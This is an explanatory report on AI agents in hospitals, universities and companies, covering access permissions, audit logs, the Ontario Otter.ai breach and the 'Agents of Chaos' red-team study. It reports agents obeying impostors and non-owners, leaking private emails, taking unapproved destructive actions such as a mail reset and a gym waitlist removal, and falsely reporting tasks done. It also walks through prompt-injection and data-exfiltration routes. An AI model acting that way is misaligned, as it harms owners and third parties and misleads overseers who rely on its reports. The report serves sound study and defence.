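# AI agents inside universities, hospitals and companies: access, authority and accountability

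## How an AI agent gets access to an organisation's systems

An AI agent is software that uses a language model (a program that generates text in response to text) to plan and take actions through tools over several steps. Hospitals, universities and companies began by using language models to summarise documents and draft letters. Some have since connected them to email, records databases and payment systems, and let them write to patients, students or customers in the organisation's name. For each connection, somebody decided what the program may see and do. When an agent sends the wrong letter or changes the wrong record, people ask who gave it access, what it did and who has to answer for it, which are old questions in administration. Two organisations are usually involved. The deployer, such as a university, puts the agent to work, and the provider is the company that supplies the model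 or the agent product.

A chatbot returns text, and nothing further happens until a person uses it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "AI agent" for a system that can plan and take actions toward a goal over multiple iterations, and stresses that such systems perform actions, whereas a chat assistant describes them. *AI Agents*, a University of Kansas campus advisory from June 2026, explains the practical difference: a chatbot's mistake is a wrong answer, but an agent can act on its mistake by deleting files or changing grades, often before anyone can step in. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offer agent modes alongside ordinary chat, so a deployer learns more from what a product connects to than from its name.

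### Connectors and permissions

A language model on its own produces only text. To act on anything, it needs a connector, a link that lets an agent read from or write to another system. The connector gives the agent's software a list of operations, such as "search the mailbox", "open a message" and "send a message". The model generates a request for one of them, and the software passes the request to the mail system. The software then adds the result to the text from which the model generates its next step. This cycle can repeat many times before the person who set the task sees anything. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US standards agency NIST, describes one common format for connectors, the Model Context Protocol, which gives agents a consistent way to find and use outside tools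 and data.

The system at the other end of the connector makes two checks. Authentication establishes who or what is asking for access, using a password, a key or a token (a digital pass). Authorisation determines what that person or program may do. For example, a mail system can authenticate an agent but authorise it only to read. A name in a chat window is not authentication, and Shapira and colleagues warn against confusing a displayed identity with verified authority. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom list checking permissions only at start-up as a danger. If a system does this, an attacker can exploit an outdated permission to do something that a new check would have refused.

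It matters a great deal whether an agent is authorised only to read data or also to change it. Read access can cause harm, since an agent may send what it reads to an outside company, but write access also lets it change things for people who never dealt with it. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate relayed an ABC News report about an AI assistant whose user wanted to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved that, and the assistant could not undo it.

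### Three ways in, and what the log shows

An audit log records who did what in a system and when. The way an agent gets access largely determines how useful the recorded identity is.

The quickest way to give an agent access is through a person's account. The agent then acts with that person's permissions, an arrangement security specialists call delegated identity. In the crudest version, an employee hands over a password or runs the agent on a computer where they have already signed in. The system authenticates the employee and logs the agent's actions as the employee's. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two NIST specialists, describes this as already a common pattern and objects that it opens gaps in accountability, because nobody can later prove whether the person or the agent acted.

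An employee can delegate access to an agent without sharing a password by agreeing to a consent screen, after which the system issues a token for the agent. In Microsoft's scheme, the user is the token's subject and the agent is its actor, so the log can record both. Graeber staged such a case in May 2026 for *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a series of posts for the security firm Red Canary. He consented to an agent acting for him at 15:06, and at 15:27 it sent an email with the subject line "Here is your invoice" to a fictional finance chief at another company. The agent could do only what his roles and its own permissions both allowed. The log entry contained both Graeber's address and the agent's identifier, but it does not show whether he had seen the email before it was sent.

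A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. Stanford's guide for its own community, *Responsible Agentic AI*, advises people to use separate service accounts for agents where feasible and to avoid connecting agents directly to personal or administrator accounts. The log then shows the service account's name, so at least an employee does not appear to have done something a program did. It does not show who gave the program its task. If the account relies on a fixed key, anyone who holds the key can use it, as NIST points out, and two agents that share a key may look identical in the log. Microsoft advises against using its traditional equivalent, the service principal, for agents because deployers do not have to name a responsible sponsor and the log entries do not identify an agent as an agent. Microsoft supplies the alternative, which is a reason to read its advice with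 some care. But the missing sponsor is a real gap, since a service account can easily remain after everyone has forgotten why it exists.

The alternative is to register the agent under its own identity. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) argue that agents able to act by themselves need their own credentials, permissions and audit trails. Such an identity is technically similar to a service account, but it also marks the account as belonging to an agent and ties it to named people. In Microsoft's version, an owner looks after the technical side, while a sponsor is accountable for the agent on the business side and decides whether it stays in service. Some agents also get a user account for work in which they function as what Microsoft calls "a digital worker". Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity* describes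 a preview product whose agents can have a mailbox and appear in the organisation chart.

In principle, the log should then show which agent acted and lead to the person behind it, but in practice it has fallen short. In another of Graeber's tests, an agent using its own identity added a new secret, in effect a password, to a template from which a deployer creates agents. The audit log showed the agent's name but classed it as an ordinary program, with the value "notAgentic" in the field meant to identify agents. Only a separate sign-in log classed it correctly. Graeber also found that when an agent with a user account posted a link in a chat channel, the chat window labelled the sender as an agent, but the audit entry looked like any employee's. The product was still in preview, and Microsoft acknowledged in an FAQ that its audit logs did not distinguish agents by default. Separate Microsoft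 documentation describes a revised log format and includes instructions for administrators to use the agent field to identify agents.

South and colleagues note that one agent may alternate between working independently and working on a user's behalf, so an investigator may have to establish which arrangement applied to each action. Official guidance is unfinished. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has released a summary of the comments on its draft paper and is still inviting comments on how existing identity standards should apply to agents.

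### Least privilege and prompt injection

Least privilege means giving an account only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task lasts. The Australian Signals Directorate's examples of breaking this rule include a calendar bot that serves one user but can see everybody's meetings, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The rule is fairly easy to apply to a payroll program, which does the same thing every month. But an agent chooses its steps as it goes, and Booth and colleagues leave open how a deployer should set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. A permission also doesn't limit the purpose for which an agent uses its access. In one of the Directorate's hypothetical cases, an agent that installs security patches receives a request to patch every machine and also clean up the firewall logs. It deletes the logs because its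 broad write access allows it to.

Prompt injection works because a model receives the deployer's instructions and the contents of an email in the same stream of text. An agent can wrongly treat a sentence in the email, or in a file or web page, as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need a password, only a way to put text where the agent will read it. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email whose text induces an email-monitoring agent to download malicious software. Filters help, but the agencies say they offer only partial protection. Booth and colleagues ask separately how to prevent injections and how to limit the damage after one succeeds. Least privilege is again much of the answer to the second question, because an injected instruction can use only the access the agent already has.

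### A registry office in five stages

In a hypothetical example, a university registry, the office that keeps student records, buys an AI assistant. At first, staff upload documents and the assistant summarises them. They are using it as a chatbot, and a bad summary of the fee rules does harm only if somebody relies on it.

The office then gives the assistant read-only access to its shared mailbox so that it can sort the morning's messages. The assistant can now read everything in the mailbox, including students' medical letters, bank details and accounts of trouble at home. Text from outsiders also reaches the model directly for the first time. If someone sends an email with a hidden instruction to forward the last fifty attachments to an outside address, the instruction might distort the assistant's summary, but the assistant cannot send the attachments anywhere.

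Once the office lets the assistant send replies, that same email becomes dangerous. The assistant also begins to speak for the university, and a student who reads that the withdrawal deadline is 1 March will reasonably take this as the registry's word. The office could require a clerk to approve each reply. That probably works for ten replies a day and less well for three hundred. NIST's specialists warn that people who face constant requests learn to click "allow" by reflex, at which point their approval no longer supports accountability.

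Suppose the assistant next gets write access to student records and marks the wrong student as withdrawn. If it uses a clerk's password, the log shows that the clerk made the change. If it uses a delegated token, the log can show both the clerk and the assistant. A service account leaves an entry such as "registry-service", and somebody has to find out what was running under that name. If the assistant has its own identity, the entry should be traceable to the assistant's sponsor. In every case, the student has a wrong record that may hold up a grant or a visa until someone corrects it.

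Finally, the office lets the assistant issue fee refunds and post notices on the university's website. The university owes money to students who withdraw, so the assistant, which can already record withdrawals, can now create the grounds for a payment and then make it. Separation of duties, the rule that no single party may both start and approve a consequential act, is meant to prevent this among human staff. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends building the rule into agent systems too, by dividing roles such as reading and acting between agents and adding human approval for high-stakes actions.

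| Stage | What it can read | What it can change | Whom its acts affect | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises documents | Files that staff upload | Nothing | Staff who rely on the summary | The clerk who reads it |
| Reads the mailbox | All messages and attachments | Nothing | Students and others who write in | The mailbox administrator, by removing the connector |
| Sends replies | The same | The office's outgoing mail | Anyone who receives a reply | A clerk, if replies wait for approval; nobody once they have gone |
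| Edits student records | Mail and student records | Addresses, enrolment status | Students, and bodies that rely on the records | The records manager, by blocking an edit or restoring the old entry |
| Issues refunds and posts notices | Mail, records and fee accounts | Payments and public web pages | Students, the university's finances, the public | A finance officer before payment; a web editor before or after posting |

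The last column lists people with the power to intervene, but they may not notice in time. For example, a finance officer who first sees the refunds in a monthly report is too late to stop them.

### Accountability and the institutional actor

A good audit log provides evidence about an act, but accountability also requires an identified person or body who must explain the act, can face sanctions for it and must put it right. A sponsor in Microsoft's sense is an identified person, but the university's rules, not the software, determine whether that sponsor can restore the student's enrolment or suffers any consequence for the error. The assistant cannot fill the role because, although it can generate an explanation, it has no job to lose and no money to compensate anyone. Shapira and colleagues accordingly use "responsibility" to mean human and institutional accountability, and the Australian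 Signals Directorate wants deployers to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies.

The word "tool" might poorly describe an agent's position in an organisation. This report uses "institutional actor" for something that has standing access and can change records, commit resources or speak in an organisation's name without approval of each act. The term does not imply personhood or moral responsibility. The registry assistant does not meet the definition while it only reads and summarises. Once it starts sending replies, it is an institutional actor unless it is set to require a clerk's approval for every message, in which case it is a drafting aid. The software is identical in both cases. The definition gives an implausible result if the clerk approves three hundred messages a day without reading them, because the assistant still counts as a drafting aid.

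The cases that follow test this definition, which could well be too broad. A payroll program has standing access and commits money every month without anyone approving each payment, yet few people would think it needs a new category. One could reply that staff fixed the payroll program's steps in advance while an agent selects its own, but the definition does not include selection, and perhaps it should. Those who hold that an agent remains its deployer's tool can object more simply that every permission in the table came from a person who could have withheld it. The category is worth keeping only if it helps explain something about how these agents acted, or who answered for them, that calling them tools leaves out.

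## An Ontario hospital: the note-taking agent that emailed patient details

On 23 September 2024, physicians at an Ontario hospital met online for hepatology rounds, where liver specialists discuss their patients. Afterwards they received an email with a summary of the discussion and access to a transcript. The email came from Otter.ai, a commercial meeting transcription service that the hospital had never approved. The account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023.

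The main source for the case is the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital dated 27 October 2025 (file number HR24-00691). The commissioner, who oversees the province's Personal Health Information Protection Act (PHIPA), withheld the hospital's name. The letter relies largely on what the hospital reported. The physicians had discussed seven patients who had been admitted and were under treatment. Otter captured details including their names, diagnoses, medical notes and treatment. The email's recipient list had 65 people.

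### A chain of valid permissions

The agent got access through an old calendar invitation, without anyone breaking in. While he worked at the hospital, the physician had joined the meeting group with his personal email address, against hospital policy. The hospital deactivated his work account when he left, but this did not affect his personal address, as the law professor Teresa Scassa explains in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*. The meeting's organiser also left him on the recurring invitation, so a link to the rounds stayed in his private calendar for another fifteen months.

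In September 2024 the physician installed Otter on his own device. He opened the account with the same personal address, which gave the tool access to his calendar, according to a law firm's summary (Ariganello, 2025). Otter can scan a calendar for meeting links, join the meetings and send notes to the other people invited. The account holder can turn off joining and sharing in separate settings, according to a help page from the University of Tennessee, Knoxville. The University of Waterloo's *Stop Otter.ai from joining meetings and sharing transcripts* warns staff that sharing is on by default. It isn't clear from the commissioner's letter whether the physician chose these settings or left them unchanged.

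| Permission | Who gave it | Had its reason ended? | Who could have withdrawn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring invitation to rounds | The meeting's organiser | Yes, in June 2023 | The organiser, or whoever handled the physician's departure |
| Otter's access to the calendar | The physician | No, he had just granted it | The physician |
| Automatic joining | The physician, by choice or by default | No, but it should not have covered the rounds | The physician |
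| Entry to the meeting through the link | The hospital, through its meeting settings | Yes, for this physician | The host, by approving each participant |
| Sending notes to everyone invited | The physician, by choice or by default | It never had one at the hospital | The physician |

Every permission worked as designed. The invitation admitted whoever held the link, the calendar connection let Otter find the invitation, and the sharing setting sent the notes to the people listed. The problem was that the physician's invitation should have expired by then, and Otter inherited the access it gave him. The hospital could have cancelled the invitation at any time without his help, and the host could have kept Otter out by approving each participant. The physician could have withdrawn the other three permissions, but he may well have forgotten that his calendar still contained a hospital meeting.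 Limiting Otter to the least privilege it needed would hardly have helped, because a note-taker that joins meetings needs to read a calendar.

### Containment and the deletion request

The hospital cancelled the invitation and told everyone on the recipient list to delete the email. Fifty-three of the 65 replied that they had deleted it or never received it. The other 12 had apparently left the hospital. A few of them may have left after the meeting, but 12 is nearly a fifth of the list, which suggests that the organiser had not been removing people when they left. If so, the email would have reached former staff who had no reason to read about these patients, besides the physician with the Otter account.

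Otter also had a copy, and the hospital told the former physician to ask the company to delete it. He confirmed that he had removed hospital material from his own accounts and devices, but did not respond to the request about Otter. The commissioner's office assumed that the hospital had turned to him because he was the account holder, and concluded that it should have made the request itself. Under PHIPA, the hospital was the custodian, meaning that it had custody or control of the patients' information. Otter might have been slow to act for a hospital that had no account or contract with it. But the hospital relied on someone it no longer employed, and thirteen months after the meeting it still had no confirmation that the recording had been deleted.

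On 17 December 2024, twelve weeks after the meeting, the hospital reported the breach to the commissioner and wrote to five of the seven patients. The other two had died. The hospital wrote to the estate trustee of one and, finding no trustee for the other, put a copy of the letter in that patient's electronic record.

The hospital had to explain what had happened and repair it. PHIPA requires custodians to protect health information against unauthorised use, disclosure and copying. Administrative penalties can reach $50,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *AI Scribes and Privacy Risks* (2026). In a letter, the commissioner imposed no penalty but made eight recommendations, all addressed to the hospital, and asked for a progress report by 27 January 2026. Minutti (2025), in *AI in Ontario's Health Sector*, a presentation from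 the commissioner's office, describes custodians as ultimately accountable for their staff and for anyone else handling records on their behalf. Otter was not acting on the hospital's behalf in any ordinary sense, but the hospital still had to answer for the breach because it held the information and had left Otter a way to reach it.

### Which remedies deal with the agent

By the time of the letter, the hospital had already set its firewall to block Otter and similar tools on site, added AI to its privacy training and revised its information technology policy. The physician had completed privacy training in 2021 and 2022, when it did not cover AI. The firewall block and new training would probably not have prevented this breach, because he was not on site in September 2024 and had left the hospital the year before. The revised policy's instruction to check the participant list for unapproved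 AI tools and remove them before discussing patients is more relevant to this breach.

Half of the commissioner's eight recommendations are ordinary housekeeping:

- delete the email from the hospital accounts of the 12 people who had left, and follow up with any who received it elsewhere;
- make it clearer that staff may do hospital work only on approved devices;
- audit the offboarding process, so that all access, calendar invitations included, ends as soon as someone leaves;
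- state in policies and training that a privacy breach can bring administrative penalties.

Two more recommendations are that the hospital ask Otter directly to delete the recording it holds, and that the hospital change its breach protocol so that the privacy office makes such requests immediately.

The other two recommendations are aimed at AI tools. The first is a compulsory "lobby" for every virtual meeting that discusses patients' information, in which the host approves each participant by hand. The commissioner says this is meant to make it less likely that an unauthorised AI tool joins automatically, though a lobby would equally stop a person with an old link. *An Uninvited Guest* (Vosburg, 2026) gives some practical support for the idea. Vosburg, a technologist at Carleton College in Minnesota, tested Otter after a faculty member reported that it had joined a Google Meet call uninvited.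 In his tests the note-taker announced itself and appeared among the participants, and a waiting room seemed to keep it out unless the host let it in. Ejecting it worked only until the next meeting link on the user's calendar. He also found that Otter's browser extension could record a call without notifying the others, which a lobby would not prevent if the person running the extension had a right to be there. A lobby also works only if the host checks the names, and a host admitting dozens of colleagues may approve them by reflex. NIST's specialists see the same weakness in repeated consent requests.

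The other is an AI governance and accountability framework, with a committee, written policies, risk management, monitoring, human oversight, a route for complaints and contractual safeguards. The hospital already had a governance programme and a committee that included its privacy office. Such a framework governs the tools a hospital buys and uses. Nobody would have submitted an app on a former employee's device for approval, so no committee would have considered it.

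The case also doesn't quite fit the term "shadow AI", which normally means staff using unapproved tools for their work. This physician was no longer on the staff, and there is no sign that he wanted notes of the hospital's meetings. Patricia Kosseim, the commissioner, nonetheless called the case an illustration of shadow AI in BetaKit's *As AI scribes flood healthcare, experts stress need for responsible adoption*, and a later presentation, *Artificial Intelligence* (Minutti, 2026), does the same. The difference matters because the standard remedies for shadow AI, training and acceptable-use rules, are meant for employees.

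### A calendar problem or an AI problem

The breach resulted partly from the hospital's poor management of a calendar. If the organiser had removed the physician in June 2023, nothing he installed afterwards would have mattered. The commissioner's letter identifies two "critical security gaps", the personal address and the uncancelled invitation, and neither involves AI. A former employee with a working link could also have listened to the rounds himself.

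As Scassa observes, the physician apparently stayed away from the rounds after he left, while his AI agent, Otter, attended. For fifteen months the forgotten invitation did no known harm, since to use it he would have had to open the link to a meeting he had no business attending. Otter joined without his having to make that decision, then recorded the discussion and distributed the notes. Otherwise he would have had to do both deliberately and, if his colleagues noticed him, over their objections. On this view, nobody decided that Otter should do any of these things.

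That is true of this meeting but too strong as a general description. Vosburg could not get Otter to start recording unless he had told it to or had enabled automatic recording earlier. He concluded that in the cases people report, someone has probably made that choice at least once, even if they have forgotten it. The physician did give Otter access to his calendar. He presumably never considered whether that permission should extend to a confidential meeting at his old hospital, and no step in the tool required anyone to consider it.

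Much of this may have been plain automation rather than AI. A much simpler program could find a link, join a call and email a list, and nothing in the letter suggests that a language model chose any of these steps. Scassa calls Otter an agent because it carries out a series of tasks with some autonomy, but it is a borderline case under a definition that requires planning. The breach is better evidence about standing permissions than about a model's judgement, although AI transcription did matter for privacy because it made the recording quick to read and easy to circulate.

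Otter was also not an institutional actor at the hospital. It had standing access, but it changed no hospital records, committed no money and did not speak in the hospital's name. The whole harm was that it disclosed information, which the definition of an institutional actor does not cover.

The objection is therefore right that the easiest fix is to cancel invitations when people leave. But the agent matters too, because tools like Otter use access that people have forgotten about. The forgotten permission can also be on the user's side. Vosburg describes how Otter may still join the meetings of someone who tried it a year ago and never opened it again, because the calendar connection outlasts the trial. An employer can audit its own invitations, but old permissions that employees, students or visitors gave to apps on their own accounts are much harder for it to find.

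### The January 2026 guidance on AI scribes

On 28 January 2026, the day after the hospital's progress report was due, the commissioner published guidance on AI scribes, tools that record clinical conversations and draft notes for the patient's record. The guidance itself is not binding, as the law firm Aird & Berlis notes in *The Rise of AI Scribes*, but it interprets duties in PHIPA that are. The guidance recommends that a custodian assess the privacy impact before introducing a scribe, then monitor the product for changes made by the vendor.

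Several provisions correspond to what went wrong with Otter. A governance committee should have the power to approve, pause or modify a system, according to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), and written policies should identify which systems the custodian has authorised. Vendors should promptly report unexpected behaviour, and oversight should continue until the custodian takes the system out of service. BLG's *What health organizations need to know about the new AI scribe guidelines* (2026) describes deleting the recording and transcript as best practice once a clinician has checked and stored the summary. Minutti states explicitly that custodians have the same obligations during a free trial as under a paid contract, which is relevant to Otter because anyone can try it for free.

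The guidance also generally requires patients' consent, because no provision of PHIPA explicitly allows a scribe to collect health information without it. This works in a consulting room, where a doctor can ask the patient. At the hepatology rounds, the participants were physicians, and none of them knew there was a scribe that required consent. The guidance is mostly addressed to custodians who have chosen a scribe, and it is thorough for them, but it offers less help against a tool that joins a meeting through someone else's calendar.

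Choosing a scribe from an approved list doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Ontario had approved 18 scribe vendors by early 2026. In May the province's auditor general reported that most of the approved tools produced inaccurate, incomplete or fabricated notes, according to the OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026). These errors make it important that clinicians review AI-generated content before relying on it or entering it in the record, as the guidance requires. Clinicians will also have more to review as scribes take on other tasks. LaCasse reports in *Canada's provincial DPAs discuss approach to medical AI scribe guidance* that, according to Minutti, the office had to concentrate on transcription but could see scribes moving towards referrals and recommendations for laboratory tests, which would take them further into clinical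 record systems.

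## The "Agents of Chaos" experiment: agents given email, files and chat accounts

In early 2026 a group of AI researchers gave six agents much wider access than the Ontario note-taker had and spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. Shapira and colleagues published eleven of the resulting cases that February in *Agents of Chaos*. The experiment took place in a laboratory and mostly affected the researchers themselves, but the agents had the sort of access an office assistant would need, including a mailbox, a chat account and a store of files.

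### How the researchers set up the agents

The agents, named Ash, Flux, Jarvis, Quinn, Doug and Mira, ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging channels, tools, a memory and a scheduler. Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the other four used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each agent ran day and night on its own virtual machine, a self-contained computer simulated on a server. It had an email account, an account on the group-chat service Discord, and files that persisted between conversations. It also had shell access, so it could run commands on its machine, in some cases with administrator's rights.

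The study distinguishes three roles. The owner sets up an agent, controls its machine and can change or revoke its permissions. The provider supplies the model. Anyone else who deals with the agent is a non-owner. Like a customer or a colleague from another department, a non-owner may have good reason to write to the agent but has no right to command it. Twenty researchers took part, mostly as non-owners.

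These roles existed for the agent mainly as text. OpenClaw keeps an agent's rules of conduct, persona, notes about its owner and long-term memory in ordinary text files, and feeds most of them to the model at every turn. The agent can edit all of these files, so an owner can change how it works by talking to it, but anyone else who persuades it to make an edit can change its rules too. In one case, a non-owner persuaded Ash to adopt a jointly written "constitution" and keep a link to it in its memory. The non-owner could still edit the document, and Ash later followed rules added to it, including one that led it to remove people from the Discord server.

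### Four failures

Non-owners asked Doug and Mira to run commands and to list, create and transfer files, none of which served the agents' owner. The agents complied with most of these requests. Doug refused to arrange a meeting with its owner but disclosed the owner's private email address. Another non-owner said he was in a hurry to find some messages. Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him.

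Jarvis managed the mailbox of an invented owner, a graphic designer called Daniel Varga. The researchers had planted emails there containing a made-up Social Security number (a US identity number), a bank account number and medical details. Jarvis refused when a non-owner asked directly for the Social Security number, but when the non-owner asked for the emails instead, Jarvis supplied them unredacted. The refusal evidently depended on how the request was worded rather than who was asking. An ordinary mail system would have blocked both requests because the non-owner had no right to open the mailbox, but Jarvis had that right and used it on the non-owner's behalf.

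In another case, a non-owner emailed Ash a fictional password, and Ash agreed to keep it secret. Ash then announced in a Discord channel that it would reply silently by email, which revealed to everyone there that a secret existed. The non-owner asked Ash to delete the email, but its mail program had no delete command. Ash listed several alternatives, including resetting the whole account, and asked for confirmation before running the reset. The non-owner confirmed. The reset wiped the mail program's local settings, so Ash couldn't use email until its owner reinstalled the program by hand. The email was still on the mail company's server. In its discussion, "Agents of Chaos" later refers to the deletion of the owner's "entire mail server", which overstates the damage described in its own account of the case. Ash did ask before acting, as many deployers would want, but it asked the non-owner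 who had made the request instead of its owner.

In the fourth case, a non-owner posed as Ash's owner. The attempt failed in a channel where Ash could compare the account's permanent identifier with earlier messages, but it worked in a separate conversation, where Ash had no earlier messages to check and relied on the displayed name. On the impostor's instructions, Ash wiped or rewrote the files that held its memory, tool settings and persona, and accepted new instructions about who had administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent identifier into the agent's instructions. That would help on Discord, but identifying the owner is harder for an agent that also takes requests by email and other routes.

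In all four cases, the agent had proper access and used it for someone who lacked it. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a reliable representation of whom the agent serves and whom its actions affect. Without one, they write, agents tend to satisfy whoever is most urgent, recent or coercive. Ash's owner had deployed it and could overrule it at any time, but during a conversation it worked for whoever was talking to it. An investigator who knows who deployed an agent therefore may not know whose wishes it carried out.

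It is also unclear who should be held responsible for the reset. Shapira and colleagues name the non-owner who asked for it, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, OpenClaw's developers and the model's provider, but leave the question open. In practice, the owner repaired the damage because his mail program no longer worked.

### Reports of work that was not done

After the reset, Ash reported that the secret was gone. Its owner opened the mailbox in a browser and found the email. The study describes similar false reports. When a researcher complained that Ash had published lab members' names without their consent, Ash removed the names from its memory files and told the researcher that the record was gone. But the names were still in the current conversation, and another researcher soon noticed the contradiction. Ash also announced more than a dozen times that it had finished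 responding, but kept responding. In another test, it declared "Setup Complete!" after starting two background programs that would have run indefinitely on its owner's server.

An agent can make a false report without intending to deceive. Ash had reset something, but it reported as if the local settings were the whole mailbox. False reports weaken supervision whether or not they are intentional. Nobody who delegates work can watch every step, so an owner relies on the agent's report to decide when to look more closely, and is less likely to look when the agent falsely reports that a task is done. If the password had been real, its owner might have gone on using it. Shapira and colleagues point out that people or software may also base later decisions on the false record.

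An audit log could have recorded that the reset ran, but not that the email was still on another company's server. A person exposed the error by checking the mailbox itself. Several later studies score agents by checking the final state of the mailboxes and files, regardless of what the agents say they have done.

### What the agents resisted

The paper also describes five attempts that did not go as the researchers expected. One agent refused to pass hidden instructions on to other agents, whether they came as encoded text or inside an image. It also rejected messages disguised as system settings, through more than 14 variations of one approach. Another agent would not forge the sender's address on an email, even when a researcher insisted that the exercise was harmless. Jarvis, which had readily disclosed the emails, refused to change a bank account number in the stored copies, although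 it was technically able to.

Doug and Mira also rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They were right, but their check was poor because they asked the owner's Discord account for confirmation, which an impostor controlling that account would also have given. The last attempt turned out better than its designer had planned. Doug had refused a researcher's request to move a file, while Mira had complied. When the agents discussed the requests, Doug warned that they followed a pattern, and Mira replied that it would stop granting them.

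The agents did better when a request resembled a known kind of attack, such as forgery or an urgent message about stolen accounts, and worse when it looked like office work. This pattern is rough. Several researchers failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded, and "Agents of Chaos" does not record every failed attempt, so nobody can calculate how often the agents resisted.

### What the study can support

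Shapira and colleagues compare their method to penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses and a single success proves that one exists. They did not set out to estimate failure rates. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) object in *ClawsBench* that the study had no structured scoring or controlled conditions. *ClawSafety* (2026), which describes another test of such agents, treats open-ended exploration and benchmarks as complementary, because exploration finds types of failure and benchmarks measure how often they happen.

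The set-up was also looser than a careful organisation would choose, with no restrictions on tools. Giving each agent only the access it needed, known as least privilege, would have prevented some of the damage, such as the endless background programs. It would have helped less with Jarvis, which had to read the mailbox to do its job.

The agents had limited independence. People installed software for them and rescued them when they got stuck, the scheduler often failed, and most actions began with a message from a human. The evidence is therefore mainly about how agents respond to people rather than what they do unattended. It also comes mostly from one model, Kimi K2.5. Ash and Jarvis, which ran on that model, account for three of the four cases above and for the 124 emails in the other. The study did not compare the models under equal conditions, though, and Anthropic has since released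 several newer versions of Opus.

### Later studies that give rates

Li and colleagues tested six models in mock versions of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, document and file services, with 20 ordinary tasks and 24 that included something harmful to avoid. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models invented account details and exposed the models to phishing, where a fake site asks for a password. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants on errands with traps, such as a user who hints at contacting someone but has not authorised it. The researchers work for Wajo AI, which sells Fo, one of the assistants tested. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, searched for harmless requests that could end badly when an agent combined tools from 30 simulated services.

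| Study | What counted as a failure | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A harmful action, such as forwarding confidential data or deleting protected emails | 7% to 33%, depending on the model and the software around it |
| Ahmed and colleagues, user asks the agent to sign in | Account details reach an unauthorised site | 19.9% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 76.7% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Ahmed and colleagues, agent sorts an inbox | The same | 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8; 40.1% for Qwen3.5-9B |
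| Olieslagers and colleagues | An act the user had not agreed to, a private detail shared or a claim without a source | 25% for Claude Opus 5.5, 26% for OpenClaw, 28% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 6% for Fo |
| Jung and colleagues | Any harmful outcome from a harmless request | 7.6% (Claude Opus 4.8) to 31.6% (GLM-5.2) |

These rates aren't comparable, and they don't predict how often an agent would fail in a real office, because the researchers built the scenarios to go wrong. The study by Li and colleagues is the closest to *Agents of Chaos*, since it includes both OpenClaw and Claude Opus 4.6. On OpenClaw, the five best models completed 53% to 63% of the ordinary tasks and had unsafe action rates of 7% to 23%. More capable models were not consistently safer. These failures occurred even though the agents had written safety rules and much tighter permissions than Ash, with OpenClaw limiting them to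 six shell commands.

A low leak rate can also mean that an agent does very little. When Claude Opus 4.8 sorted an inbox, it leaked details in only 1.8% of the phishing cases studied by Ahmed and colleagues, but left 88.3% of the legitimate requests undone. When the user told it to sign in, it left only 6.6% undone but leaked in 31.2% of the phishing cases. The 31.2% figure needs some care because the study counts an unencrypted connection to the correct address as a leak, and this category produced more than a third of the model's leaks. When the researchers supplied the official web address and told the agent to compare it, GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and it completed more of the legitimate tasks.

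An agent can complete its task and still violate someone's privacy. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) reports 87 privacy violations by agents, and in 67 of them the agent completed its task. In one, an agent organising a family reunion sent a group email that told a resort about relatives' health needs. A supervisor who checked only whether the email had been sent would have missed the violation. Agents can also leak information without completing the task. In *Capable but Careless* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, Kimi K2.6 did so in 22.2% of scenarios.

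The Wajo figures probably overstate the harm done by rival systems. Olieslagers and colleagues read every violation their graders had flagged and classed only 15 of Claude Opus 5.5's 43 as clear harms. The rest were disputable or were errors by the graders or the test software. The stricter count still leaves clear harms in about 9% of the model's runs. They found none among Fo's ten violations, though they were judging their own company's product.

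### The lethal trifecta

The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", offers a way to judge an agent's vulnerability to data theft without measuring its failure rate. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker use a prompt injection to make the agent send out private data: access to that data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If any one of the three is missing, the theft fails.

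An email agent normally has all three, as the university registry's assistant did once it could send replies. An email agent's mailbox may also receive password-reset links, which can give access to the owner's other accounts.

An agent that can load an image from an outside website can also send data to that site, because the image's address can carry stolen data. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which let agents email a user's own inbox without approval. The messages could contain outside images, so a user who opened one might give an attacker links to private files.

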